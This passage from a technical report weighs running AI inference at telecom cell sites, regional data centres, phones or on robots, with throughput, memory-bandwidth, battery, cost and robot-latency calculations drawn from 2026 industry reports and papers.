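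Nvidia also says the regional sites cut the cost per token by 52.8 percent in normal traffic and by 76.1 percent in a burst. It says a central cluster uses part of the 500 milliseconds on the network, so it has to leave its chips partly idle to avoid late answers. Within the time limit, the regional sites handled 2.1 times as many tokens as the central cluster in normal traffic and about 4.1 times as many in the burst. If the same four chips produce that much more output, each token costs 52 percent less in normal traffic and 76 percent less in the burst.

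Nvidia's reported savings are therefore almost exactly the throughput figures in another form, which suggests that the calculation treats a chip in a small building as costing no more to house than one in a large data centre. ABI Research's *NVIDIA Launches AI Grid Initiative with AT&T, Comcast, and Other Major Telcos* instead predicts that spreading GPUs over many sites will bring significant costs for hardware, cooling and site upgrades. The advantage also depends on the deadline. Summarising documents overnight, for example, has no 500-millisecond limit, and a central cluster can keep its chips fully busy on that work.

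Elbaz and Nvidia can both be right, because they compare different locations for inference. In Comcast's test, regional sites did better than one central cluster for live conversation in heavy traffic. That result is not a reason to move inference further out, from regional sites to the mast.

### What was running by the end of 2026

AT&T has gone furthest towards a paid service. It uses GPUs at six regional data centres, which the equipment maker Cisco manages, mainly to analyse customers' camera feeds. A six-month pilot in a Dallas business district led to work with public agencies, and TanMar, an oilfield services firm in Louisiana, is trying the system to read licence plates and watch its fences. AT&T has ruled out GPUs at cell sites for now. According to Fierce Network's *AT&T* (2026), AT&T manager Andy Foerstner said in June that customers were asking for local language models for the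 first time in a decade, but added, "We don't have a productized offer".

The other projects are mostly earlier in their development.

| Operator | What it has tried | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US | Analysis of video from cities, power lines and worksites | Pilots, using hardware for cell sites and switching offices | T-Mobile |
| Comcast | Advertising tailored to a household, an assistant for small businesses, gaming | Field trial | Washburn |
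| Spectrum | Computer graphics for film studios | Demonstration | Washburn |
| Akamai | Inference for business customers | Service announced in 2025 with 20 target locations; thousands of GPU servers promised | Washburn |
| Indosat | AI and 5G on shared computers | Confined to a research facility in March 2026 | IEEE ComSoc |
| SoftBank | Outside AI tasks on spare radio capacity | Demonstration; a handful of AI-RAN sites planned | IEEE ComSoc |

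Two of these uses are not really AI inference. Spectrum's demonstration renders film images, and Comcast's gaming trial uses GPUs to run Nvidia's GeForce NOW service, which consumers already pay $10 or $20 a month for. Both could still help pay for the chips. Nvidia describes Indosat's work more generously than the table does, as "pre-commercial field validation", but that still means customers are not yet paying for it.

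Operators tested AI-RAN outside the laboratory in the autumn but had not yet put it into ordinary service. In October T-Mobile made what Nvidia called the world's first live AI-RAN call, from a site in Bellevue, Washington, and the Finnish operator Elisa ran calls, mobile data and video analysis together in a field test, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia updates on AI-RAN telco projects at Berlin event*. BT plans a field trial in Birmingham in 2027, and Deutsche Telekom plans to move beyond the laboratory the same year, according to *打电话、传数据，还能跑AI，英伟达联手诺基亚改造通信网络* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nokia's chief executive said in October that commercial deployment was near, according to Tomás (2026) in *Nokia says AI-RAN nears commercial deployment as radio networks grow 10%*.

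Nvidia also counted nine operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that were building or expanding AI computing with its technology. Some of these projects are "AI factories", Nvidia's term for large AI data centres, so the count does not measure how much inference is moving towards the masts. In late November T-Mobile promised another AI-RAN test by the end of the year but did not name a supplier, a radio band or any targets, according to *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end* (de Looper, 2026).

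The most relevant result for robots came on 1 December, when Nokia announced that it, Nvidia and T-Mobile had tested AI-RAN at a Los Angeles stadium, where delivery robots from Serve Robotics got answers about twice as fast as from a cloud service. Cameras also counted vehicles in the car parks. The computers were on the stadium's grounds, so the setup resembled an on-premises server as much as a public network service. The trial compared the local server only with the cloud, not with a regional site, where AT&T would put the model. A stadium is also a favourable location. Woojune Kim, who runs Samsung's network business, has suggested that a GPU might make sense at a crowded venue but has doubted its value in a suburb where 500 people pass in a day.

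### Why many in the industry hesitate

In a 2025 survey, Omdia asked operators where they expected most AI inference to take place. Only 15 percent chose the far edge and 11 percent the near edge. Devices and customers' own premises ranked higher. Omdia's far edge includes local exchanges and smaller city hubs as well as cell sites, so the 15 percent were not all thinking of cell sites. Because the survey asked about the main location, an operator that chose devices could still expect useful business from inference in the network. Even so, only about a quarter of operators, which stand to gain from network inference, expected most inference to run there.

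Joe Madden of Mobile Experts wrote in Fierce Network's *Where will AI inference happen?*, "I don't see any revenue for AI edge computing in the network today", though factories were busy with AI on their own premises. Madden expects demand to spread from factories and produce a thriving market within ten years, as small machines begin to need more computation than they can carry. Madden discloses that Nokia is a client of Mobile Experts. That is a reason for caution about the forecast, but it makes the statement about revenue more believable, since Nokia would not welcome it.

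ABI Research lists MobileEdgeX, Ericsson's Edge Gravity and Cox Edge among earlier attempts to sell computing from network sites, which failed because few customers wanted it. ABI thinks AI is a more credible source of demand, but advises operators to fill a few regional sites before they build outwards. Nik Willetts, who heads the industry association TM Forum, is more doubtful. In Fierce Network's *TM Forum CEO* (2026), Willetts advises operators not to "bet the farm", partly because better chips on devices could remove the need for inference in the network before the network is ready. Suman Kanuganti, the founder of Personal AI, whose voice model did well in Comcast's test, also doubts that GPUs will become a major business for operators.

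Washburn reaches a similar view by going through Nvidia's suggested uses one at a time. People tolerate a pause of 300 to 500 milliseconds in conversation, so a voice assistant gains more from a smaller model than from a nearer server. Delivery robots travel at 3 to 5 miles an hour, which leaves time for data to reach a more distant server and return. City cameras benefit from a local server but seldom need a grid that moves work between regions. The analysis concludes that reasonable alternatives exist for every use, yet Spectrum, one of the six grid operators, hosts a licensed copy of it on its website.

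De Looper reports that Aji Ed of the equipment supplier Nokia blames a circular problem, in which uses are missing because the network has no computing power for them, and the computing power is missing because there are no uses. He may be right, in which case the present lack of revenue proves little about demand. But the same would be true of a product that nobody needs. Blackman (2026), in *Telcos doing telco things*, still called the business case "hazy" in October.

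### What would settle the dispute

An operator could test the case for inference at cell sites with a customer who already pays for it. It would run the customer's task from the mast for one week and from a regional site the next, using the same model and type of chip. If the robots keep working and the callers do not complain when the task runs from the regional site, the chip at the mast was unnecessary. If the task fails there, the customer needs the far edge. A second comparison, between the regional site and a distant data centre, would test the case for the AI grid. Both trials need to include busy periods, since Comcast's test found the largest differences during those periods.

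To support the business case, operators would have to publish how many hours a day their chips are busy and what each site costs to power, cool and visit. They would also have to show that customers renew at full price after the pilot ends. For small robots, inference at the mast should be compared with the cheapest onboard chip that could do the job. If that chip costs a few hundred dollars, a robot maker has little reason to pay for a share of a chip at the mast.

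## What memory, power and cost allow on a device

Memory largely determines whether a phone or robot can run a model without a server, because on most devices reading the model's weights for each token takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

### The speed limit set by memory

The active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in most small models means all of them. If the chip reads each of them once per token, then:

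tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

A chip that reads 273 gigabytes per second is about as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Tested* lists at 276. A model with 8 billion 16-bit (2-byte) weights occupies 16 gigabytes, so the chip can read it about 17 times a second and produce at most 17 tokens per second. Quantising the weights to 4 bits shrinks the model to 4 gigabytes and raises the limit to 68 tokens per second, but it can also affect the quality and safety of the answers.

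Phones have slower memory than the Thor, which uses LPDDR5X memory on a 256-bit connection. High-end phones use similar memory, but usually on a 64-bit connection, which would carry about 69 gigabytes per second at the same speed per bit. The phone figures below use that estimate.

| Model | Hardware | Bits per weight | Gigabytes read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 273 GB/s chip | 16 | 16 | 17 |
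| 8 billion weights | 273 GB/s chip | 4 | 4 | 68 |
| 3 billion weights | Phone, 69 GB/s | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 billion weights | Phone, 69 GB/s | 4 | 1.5 | 46 |
| 8 billion weights | Phone, 69 GB/s | 4 | 4 | 17 |

Real software falls somewhat short of these limits. Most people read fewer than ten tokens a second, so 46 is plenty for a chat. But if a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits more than a minute at that speed.

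A faster processor would hardly speed up token generation. HotHardware gives the Thor's peak as 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Even at a tenth of its peak, the chip could do the arithmetic for nearly 13,000 tokens a second, about 190 times as many as its memory allows.

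Speculative decoding uses some of that idle arithmetic. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its weights. If each reading yields three tokens on average, the limit triples. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, began allowing the method in two of its interactive tests in September, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

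### Memory for long conversations

The model also needs memory for the conversation itself. For every earlier token, each layer stores a "key", which helps the model find the earlier tokens that matter now, and a "value", which holds what it takes from them. This store is called the key-value cache, and its size is:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

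For each token, a language model stores a key and a value in every key-value head of every layer. The heads are parts of a layer that search the earlier text in parallel. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 131 megabytes. One of 128,000 tokens, the most the model accepts, takes about 17 gigabytes, which is four times the size of the model's own weights at 4 bits.

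A long cache also slows the model down, because the chip has to read it along with the weights for each new token. At 128,000 tokens, the limit on the 273-gigabyte chip falls from 68 tokens a second to 13.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, fill this memory quickly. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, cites data showing that agent tasks use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Each step's text becomes part of the next step's input, so the cache keeps growing until the task ends.

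Model designers can slow this growth by having only some layers keep a full record of the earlier text. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Shams ran on an iPhone for *Paging the Experts* (2026), 10 of the 40 layers do this, and the other 30 keep a summary of fixed size.

### How Apple fits 20 billion weights on a phone

At 4 bits per weight, Apple's 20-billion-weight model would occupy 10 gigabytes. In late 2025 the market research firm IDC expected the best phones of 2026 to stay at 12 gigabytes of working memory, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). The operating system and other apps need much of that memory.

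Apple adapted a design called a mixture of experts, in which a model contains many groups of weights, or "experts", and uses only a few of them at a time. An ordinary model of this kind chooses new experts for every token, so all of them have to be in working memory, ready for use. Apple makes the choice far less often:

1. The phone keeps the whole model in flash storage, which holds more than working memory but takes much longer to read.
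2. When a request arrives, a small part of the model reads it and chooses a set of experts.
3. The phone copies those experts into working memory and combines them with "shared experts", which every request uses.
4. The combination works like an ordinary small model, and the phone produces one token after another from it without returning to flash.
5. During a long answer, the model periodically chooses again, and the phone loads any new experts it needs.

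Apple sets the number of active weights by task, from 1 billion for speech to a maximum of 4 billion. At 4 bits each, 1 billion weights would take up half a gigabyte and 4 billion would take up 2 gigabytes. The phone that reads 69 gigabytes a second from memory could therefore produce at most 138 tokens a second with 1 billion active weights and 35 with 4 billion.

According to Apple, flash is too slow for swapping experts at every token. In Shams's experiment, an iPhone 17 Pro Max running the Qwen model this way generated between 1.8 and 3.2 tokens a second. The model has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. Each of its 40 layers uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so the phone must fetch 320 experts, or 566 megabytes, if none are already in memory. With all the weights in fast enough memory, the limit for 3 billion active weights at 4 bits would be 46 tokens a second.

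Keeping recently used experts in memory had limited benefit. Shams replayed the expert choices from five recorded answers with room for 303 experts. To make room for a new expert, the software discarded the one that had gone unused the longest. But the model always used at least 312 other experts before it returned to the same one, so the software had always discarded an expert before the model used it again. With room for 341 experts, 39 percent were still in memory when the model returned to them. Even a schedule based on all the future choices reached only 57 percent.

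Both flash and other parts of Shams's experimental software contributed to the low speed. In a separate test, a larger cache cut the amount of data read by 43 percent but the total time by only 20 percent. Still, the volume of reading is hard to overcome. The phone fetched 319 gigabytes of expert weights for one request with a 512-token answer. Under Apple's design, a fresh set of 4 billion 4-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, so even ten complete changes of experts during the answer would require reading only 20 gigabytes.

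Experts chosen for the start of an answer may suit the end less well, which is presumably why Apple's model chooses again from time to time. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* notes that Apple had published no benchmark results when it announced the model. The model's human ratings for speech and dictation are good, but they do not measure how much of a 20-billion-weight model's ability remains when at most a fifth of its weights are used at once. Of the iPhones on sale at the time of the announcement, only the 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air could run the model.

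### Heat and battery

Nvidia's Thor can draw up to 130 watts. A phone has no fan and would become too hot to hold at a fraction of that, so it has to work slowly or in short bursts.

Shams recorded the power use of one request that took 4 minutes and 23 seconds and produced 512 tokens. It used about 1.9 percent of the phone's battery, or 1 percent for every 264 tokens (roughly 200 words). The battery drained at a rate of 26.5 percent an hour. At that rate, a full charge would last a little under four hours, and an assistant running continuously through an eight-hour shift would need more than two. These figures are the phone software's estimate for a single run, and they include the screen's power use. The heavy reading from flash probably increased the drain, and a small model that fits in memory should use less energy per token.

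The phone's heat became noticeable after about 15 minutes of work. Shams planned 14 requests, each to start only when the phone reported a normal temperature. During the twelfth, the phone's thermal state rose from "nominal" to "fair", the second of four levels, which ended the experiment under its rules. The phone had not crashed, and the change in thermal state does not prove that it had slowed down. In other tests, four runs of about five minutes each stayed at "nominal", although the durations of two runs with identical settings differed by more than 10 percent. A phone of this kind can therefore handle occasional requests, but continuous use drains the battery and makes the speed less predictable.

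### Why a token costs less in a data centre

A data centre's tokens are cheap mainly because of batching, which means reading a model's weights once for many people, whereas a phone reads them for one person.

The chip that reads 273 gigabytes a second from memory can produce at most 64 tokens a second when it runs an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits for one user whose conversation has reached 2,000 tokens. If 32 such users are waiting, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to all 32 conversations, so each pass yields 32 tokens. It must still read each user's own key-value cache, which adds a total of 8.4 gigabytes to the 4 gigabytes of weights. Each pass therefore takes about 45 milliseconds, and the chip produces about 700 tokens a second in total.

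Each user now gets 22 tokens a second, which is slower than before but still faster than people read. The chip's output has risen elevenfold, so the hardware cost per token has fallen by about 91 percent. A phone rarely handles more than one request at a time, so it cannot spread the cost this way.

Large data-centre machines show how much batching can increase throughput. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that four racks of 72 GPUs each produced 1.56 million tokens a second, or 5,400 per GPU, from the model DeepSeek-R1 in the server test, which simulates requests arriving from users. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, or 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. To read them separately for every token, each GPU would need a bandwidth of about 100,000 gigabytes per second, more than 360 times the Thor's.

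A $40,000 GPU costs $1.14 an hour when its price is spread over four years. At 5,400 tokens a second, that is about 6 cents per million tokens, or 59 cents if the GPU is busy only 10 percent of the time. These figures exclude electricity, buildings, network equipment and staff, and customers pay far more than either.

The data centre's advantage may widen. Koparkar claims that, for programming by agents, Nvidia's newest racks cut the cost per token by a factor of 35 compared with the generation in the StorageReview test. Nvidia made this measurement itself, on a task that suits the new racks, so the savings on other work may be much smaller.

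### When the device is still cheaper for the provider

A phone produces tokens inefficiently, but its owner pays for them rather than the company behind the app. Suppose a free feature handles a billion short requests a day, at 300 tokens each. On the figures above, serving them from a data centre would cost about $18,000 a day in hardware if the GPUs were always busy, and about $176,000 if they were busy a tenth of the time. A smaller hosted model would cost less.

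These sums are modest for a company with that many users, so cost alone is a weaker reason for local inference than it first appears. The saving is attractive for features that run constantly and earn no direct revenue, such as dictation, text suggestions and photo search. It is greater still for a camera that analyses video all day, because the provider also avoids receiving the video. Long agent tasks are limited first by the device's battery and by how long the customer will wait.

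The provider also has costs when the model runs locally. It has to adapt the model to different chips and still host a version for owners of older phones. A provider that also makes the phone, like Apple, has to pay for enough memory in every unit, whether or not the buyer uses the AI features, and this became very expensive in 2026.

### The memory shortage of 2026

IDC traced the shortage to AI data centres. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest memory makers, moved production from the memory used in phones and laptops to the faster and more profitable kind used with AI chips. Both kinds are made from the same silicon wafers, so making more of one leaves fewer wafers for the other. Data centres can outbid phone makers partly because batching lets a gigabyte of server memory serve many customers around the clock, while a gigabyte in a phone sits idle most of the day.

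By October 2026, memory costs had risen about 350 percent in a year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC had earlier put memory at 15 to 20 percent of the cost of a mid-range phone's parts. For a phone with $100 of parts, including $15 of memory, a rise of that size would bring the memory to about $68 and the total to about $153.

The forecasts were too optimistic. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario was a 5.2 percent fall in phone shipments in 2026. Two months later, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) predicted a fall of 12.9 percent. In the third quarter, shipments fell by 22 percent to 255.3 million, the steepest drop IDC has recorded. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* gives 254.7 million from the research firm Omdia, a fall of 20 percent, and Rojas (2026), in *Memory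 chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*, reports the same percentage from Counterpoint Research. One quarter does not determine the annual figure, but IDC has also dropped its forecast of slight growth in 2027 and now expects no recovery before 2028.

The fall was uneven. Omdia found that Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell by 5 percent, while Xiaomi's fell by 29 percent and OPPO's by 39 percent. Apple and Samsung sell more expensive phones and can secure memory well in advance. Makers of cheap phones suffer most because they have little profit to absorb the increase.

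IDC also expected some makers to cut the memory in their phones, for example from 12 gigabytes to 8 at the same price. Shipment counts can't confirm this because they don't include memory size. Such a cut would directly affect local AI, because an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits needs the 4 gigabytes that would be lost. Buyers are also keeping their phones for longer, so fewer people will own one that can run the newest local models.

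For the next year or two, capable on-device AI will mostly be limited to expensive phones. App developers who want to reach everyone will still need servers, which also gives telecom operators a somewhat better argument for running models for users of cheap phones.

### How far local models trail

The most recent MLPerf round, published on 16 September 2026, added a test called Edge Agentic Inference for small local machines. The machine runs a coding agent, and the test scores accuracy and speed separately. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Thor's running time fell by a factor of 6.4. Digital Matters concludes from the edge results that software can matter as much as hardware, so owners of existing devices may benefit.

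MLPerf compares machines running a fixed model, so it measures hardware speed, not how much worse a local model is than the best hosted one. The companies that enter also tune their software for the test, and the published results don't include prices or energy use. The Thor is a poor guide to phones because it has 128 gigabytes of memory.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models a single high-end gaming card could run matched the strongest models of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard benchmarks. Epoch cautioned that the real lag may be longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on those benchmarks. Phones must trail further, since such a card has 32 gigabytes of very fast dedicated memory.

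A delay this long matters more when models improve quickly. Anthropic's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, tripled between June and November 2026. If local models were still 6 to 12 months behind in late 2026, they would have had none of that improvement. The gap matters a great deal for research or difficult programming, but little for dictation, which a small model already does well.

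More memory closes only part of the gap. The Thor could hold a model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each, which takes 35 gigabytes, but it could read those weights fewer than eight times a second. That is fast enough for a slow conversation, but a robot that has to react to what its camera sees may need a much smaller model.

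## Where a robot's model can run without reacting too late

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the tape in the box", into robot movements. Most open VLA models have fewer than 8 billion weights, so they fit easily on a robot computer like the Jetson Thor. Running them fast enough is harder, because the robot and its surroundings keep moving while the model computes.

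### From camera image to movement

On each call, the model receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. One part of the model turns the images into tokens, and a language model combines them with the instruction. A final part produces an action chunk, which is a short series of movements. For example, π0, a widely used VLA model from Physical Intelligence, produces 50 actions per call. It starts from random numbers and refines all 50 actions together in ten passes. The robot then carries out one action per control step, and the model can prepare the next chunk in the meantime.

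The robot never runs out of movements if:

call time ÷ actions per chunk < length of one control step

At 20 control steps a second, each step lasts 50 milliseconds. A call that takes 405 milliseconds and yields 50 actions averages about 8 milliseconds per action, so the model keeps up. If the same call yields only five actions, the average is 81 milliseconds, and the robot has to pause between chunks of actions.

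### What a robot can run on board

In *VLA-HWBench* (2026), Xu, Tan and colleagues timed 18 open VLA models on two small computers, the Jetson AGX Thor and a machine with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 chip. They tested 19 configurations because one model can generate actions in two ways. On the Jetson, a call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Ten configurations kept up with 20 control steps a second on the Jetson, and nine did on the AMD machine.

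The last column below gives the longest delay between a change in the scene and a movement that responds to it. It assumes the robot carries out every action in a chunk while the model computes the next chunk.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Call time on the Jetson | Actions per chunk | Time per action | Longest time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 | 77 ms | 30 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 s |
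| VLA-Adapter | 1.5 | 93 ms | 8 | 11.6 ms | 0.5 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 | 250 ms | 8 | 31.3 ms | 0.7 s |
| π0.5 | 4.1 | 405 ms | 50 | 8.1 ms | 2.9 s |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 | 6,293 ms | 8 | 787 ms | 12.6 s |

Model size explained only 9 percent of the variation in call time on the Jetson and 15 percent on the AMD machine. The number of sequential passes a model makes matters much more. VLA-0 writes its movements as numbers, one token at a time, and generating its 208 tokens takes 99 percent of the call time. OpenVLA-OFT has twice as many weights but produces a whole chunk of movements in one pass, which makes it 25 times faster.

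A model that keeps up can still react too late. π0.5, the successor to π0, meets the condition easily, but each chunk of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds. If someone moves the box just after the camera takes a picture, the model may not receive an image of the change for 2.5 seconds, and it then needs another 0.4 seconds to respond. VLA-Adapter takes longer per action but reacts about six times sooner because its chunks are short. A robot can also drop the rest of a long chunk and switch to a newer one, but this requires more model calls, and the robot can jerk when it switches.

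*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) measured how old images affect success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. With no delay, the robot completed about 61 percent of the tasks. When each chunk of actions was based on an image 20 control steps old (one second at LIBERO's rate), it completed 10 to 12 percent. Adding a small network that corrected every action using a fresh image kept the success rate at about 58 percent. This suggests that a robot can tolerate a slow main model if a faster one corrects its actions using current images.

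Better software can shorten the calls. Xu and colleagues cut the call time for a version of π0.5 with ten actions per chunk from 318 to 44 milliseconds on the Jetson, partly by storing weights in 4 bits. However, the fastest software supports only two of the 18 models and runs only on the Jetson. Compiling the model, one of the steps, could also flip a command to the robot's gripper. The study compared the actions before and after the changes but did not test whether the robot still completed its tasks.

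### How far an arm moves while it waits

A server has faster chips than a robot, but sending images to it and actions back over a network adds delay. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a millimetre in each millisecond of delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total delay when the robot-control model π0 runs at different sites.

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Estimated delay | Distance the arm moves |
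|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | None | 52.6 ms | 26 mm |
| Nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 4 mm |
| Cloud server with a fast link | Wired | 23.4 ms | 12 mm |
| Nearby server | 5G | 27.8 ms | 14 mm |
| Nearby server | 4G | 73.0 ms | 37 mm |
| Cloud server with a slow link | 4G | 273.4 ms | 137 mm |

Jiang and colleagues calculated these delays rather than measuring them. For each operation in the model, they took the longer of the time to do the arithmetic at the chip's peak speed and the time to read the data at its full memory bandwidth. They then added the network delay. All the servers in the table use Nvidia's B100, a data-centre GPU with about 30 times the Thor's memory bandwidth, which is why a nearby server is faster than the robot's own computer. The estimates leave out the time the camera and motors need.

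Real systems run slower than the estimates. On a gaming card, well-tuned software reached 73 to 83 percent of the calculated speed. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* that a π0 call takes 156 milliseconds on a Thor limited to 70 watts, three times the estimate. An arm moves 78 millimetres in that time. The nearby server may still be faster, but the margin depends heavily on how well engineers have tuned the software at each site.

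The time between calls often matters more than the delay of a single call. According to Adamopoulos and colleagues, a robot typically calls π0 twice a second, so an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 250 millimetres between pictures. By the estimates above, the arm could move up to 276 millimetres before it reacts if the model runs on board, and up to 254 millimetres if the model runs on a nearby server. Moving the model to the faster server therefore helps little unless the robot also calls it more often.

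Tests on real robots also suggest that extra speed stops helping beyond a certain point. In *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), two small robot arms passed a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. π0.5 succeeded in 80 percent of 20 attempts on a cloud GPU, where each call took about 60 milliseconds, and matched that rate on a Thor, where each call took 144 milliseconds. On an older Jetson, calls took 440 milliseconds and success fell to 30 percent, because the arms ran out of actions and moved in jerks. Running the model on a server would therefore have improved on the older Jetson's results but not on the Thor's.

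Network delay can cancel out a server's advantage. When Pohland and colleagues added a variable delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way to the connection with a nearby workstation, success on the tape task fell from 80 to 70 percent. With 20 attempts per setting, that would be a difference of two attempts, which could easily be chance. In a separate test with the same added delay, a wheeled robot's success at avoiding a hidden obstacle fell from 100 to 80 percent. This drop is more worrying because the failures can be collisions.

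Cameras also need a lot of bandwidth. The three cameras in the tape task sent about 100 megabits per second without loss of quality, more than the 80 that Jiang and colleagues assume for a 5G upload, although their calculation sends only small still images. Compressing the video to 12 megabits per second or less made the robot less accurate. Tens of robots sending uncompressed video could fill a factory's wireless network.

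### One server for many robots

Battery life is a stronger reason to move the model off a mobile robot. Pohland and colleagues calculated it for Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm and a 216-watt-hour battery. Its sensors and motors use 30 watts, and a small computer that only sends and receives data uses another 6, so a charge lasts six hours. They found that a large onboard GPU can drain the battery up to 160 percent faster, which would cut that to about 2.3 hours. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite the same study as showing a loss of up to 45 percent of operating time, but the 160 percent figure implies a 62 percent loss. With either loss, a robot that works a full shift would need more charging breaks or spare batteries.

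Limited memory can force the same choice on cheaper robots. A mobile robot also needs models for mapping rooms, planning and avoiding obstacles. The full set took about 50 gigabytes in Pohland's tests, too much for the 32-gigabyte Jetson.

Adamopoulos and colleagues built Robion, a system that runs VLA models for a whole factory on one local server. Reading images and instructions mostly needs arithmetic, while generating actions mostly needs memory bandwidth, so Robion does both at once on the same GPU for different robots. It gives priority to the request closest to its deadline. With eight models on four GPUs, Robion served up to 64 robots and completed at least 98 percent of requests by the deadline, which was set to the time a Thor on the robot would have needed.

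At two calls a second, a 2 percent failure rate means each robot gets a late answer about every 25 seconds. This is usually harmless if the robot still has actions left from the previous chunk. Only the GPUs in the test were real. Adamopoulos and colleagues simulated the robots' requests and took the Wi-Fi delay from Jiang's estimates, so the result does not include interference or robots that drive out of range.

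At the prices in the study, four server GPUs cost about $64,000 and 64 Thors about $352,000. Even with a second set of GPUs as a backup, the server option would cost much less, though the rest of the server and the wireless network would add to its cost. When the researchers modelled the same kind of server in a cloud data centre with a fast connection, the share of requests that met the deadline was 18 to 24 percent lower at the heaviest load. This result favours a server on the factory's premises and adds little to demand for operators' sites, which has been weak so far.

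### Fast control on the robot, slow planning on a server

A robot can also keep quick reactions on board and leave slower decisions to a server. But Jiang and colleagues calculate that the obvious split, with the large language model on the server and the small action-generating part on the robot, is usually slower than running everything on the robot. The server has to send the model's key-value cache, the intermediate results it stored while processing the images and instruction, which takes about 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G.

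Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, avoid the wait by training two models to tolerate old data. A model with 7 billion weights runs on a server and sends a summary of what the robot should do. A small model near the robot combines the latest summary with the current camera image and acts without waiting for the next summary. During training, the researchers gave the large model both old and current images, but always asked for the action that was correct now. The large model therefore learned to describe the task, and the small one to correct for what had changed.

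They tested the design on a real arm that had to put a toy bear in a box while someone moved the target. In ten attempts at each delay, it succeeded nine times with no added delay, nine with an extra 400 milliseconds and seven with an extra second. VLASH, a rival method that predicts where the robot will be when it acts, succeeded nine, three and zero times at the same delays. Ten attempts are few, but the gap at one second is too wide to be luck. However, the part of the system meant to run on the robot ran on a workstation with a powerful gaming graphics card, so the test does not show that the design can run on a battery-powered machine.

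*Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) simulates a wheeled robot that plans its own path and avoids obstacles, while a cloud model only chooses its next waypoint. The cloud takes about six seconds to answer. The waypoints are 5 to 6 metres apart and the robot moves at up to 0.22 metres per second, so it has more than 20 seconds to get a reply before it arrives. The robot also uses a map of Wi-Fi strength to send its request from a place with good reception, provided it can expect a signal further on when the reply comes back.

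These arrangements fail differently when the link breaks:

- A robot with its whole model on board carries on.
- If the whole model is on a server, the robot can finish the actions it already has. At 50 control steps a second, a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second.
- Peng's robot keeps acting on its last summary and its own camera. The researchers warn that a long interruption can make even the summary wrong, so the robot still needs a local fallback.
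- Liu's robot drives to its current waypoint and stops there if no answer has arrived.

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a slow wheeled robot in an empty corridor, but it may be dangerous for a robot that is helping a person lift something heavy or blocking an emergency exit.

### When the network controls the robot

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. If a robot depends on a remote VLA model, the wireless link and the server become part of that loop, so anyone who can interfere with either can affect how the robot acts. An attacker within radio range can jam the signal without breaking any encryption, which can stop the robots or make them act on old images. VLASH's results show how badly delay alone can affect a robot's performance.

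The server also concentrates the risk, because an intruder who takes it over at Robion could send harmful movement commands to 64 robots at once. A harmless program running on the same server can also delay the robots. When Pohland and colleagues ran a mapping program on the same GPU as π0.5, the robot's calls took 75 to 230 percent longer under two common ways of sharing the chip. A 230 percent increase would lengthen a 60-millisecond call to about 200 milliseconds. An operator that rents spare capacity to other customers would therefore have to reserve enough for the robots.

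Some designs put safety checks on the server too. *ROSA* (2026) describes a shared pool of GPUs for robot factories, where one model checks whether a person has entered the danger zone around an arm. If that is the only such check, jamming the link also stops the robot from detecting people. A safer design would add a sensor and a simple controller on the robot that limit its speed and force and stop it near people, whatever the server sends. The robot should also check the origin and age of each message to reject forged or outdated actions. Running the whole model on the robot removes the dependence on the link, though an adversarial patch could still make the model misinterpret camera images.

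### The field data that would settle the choice

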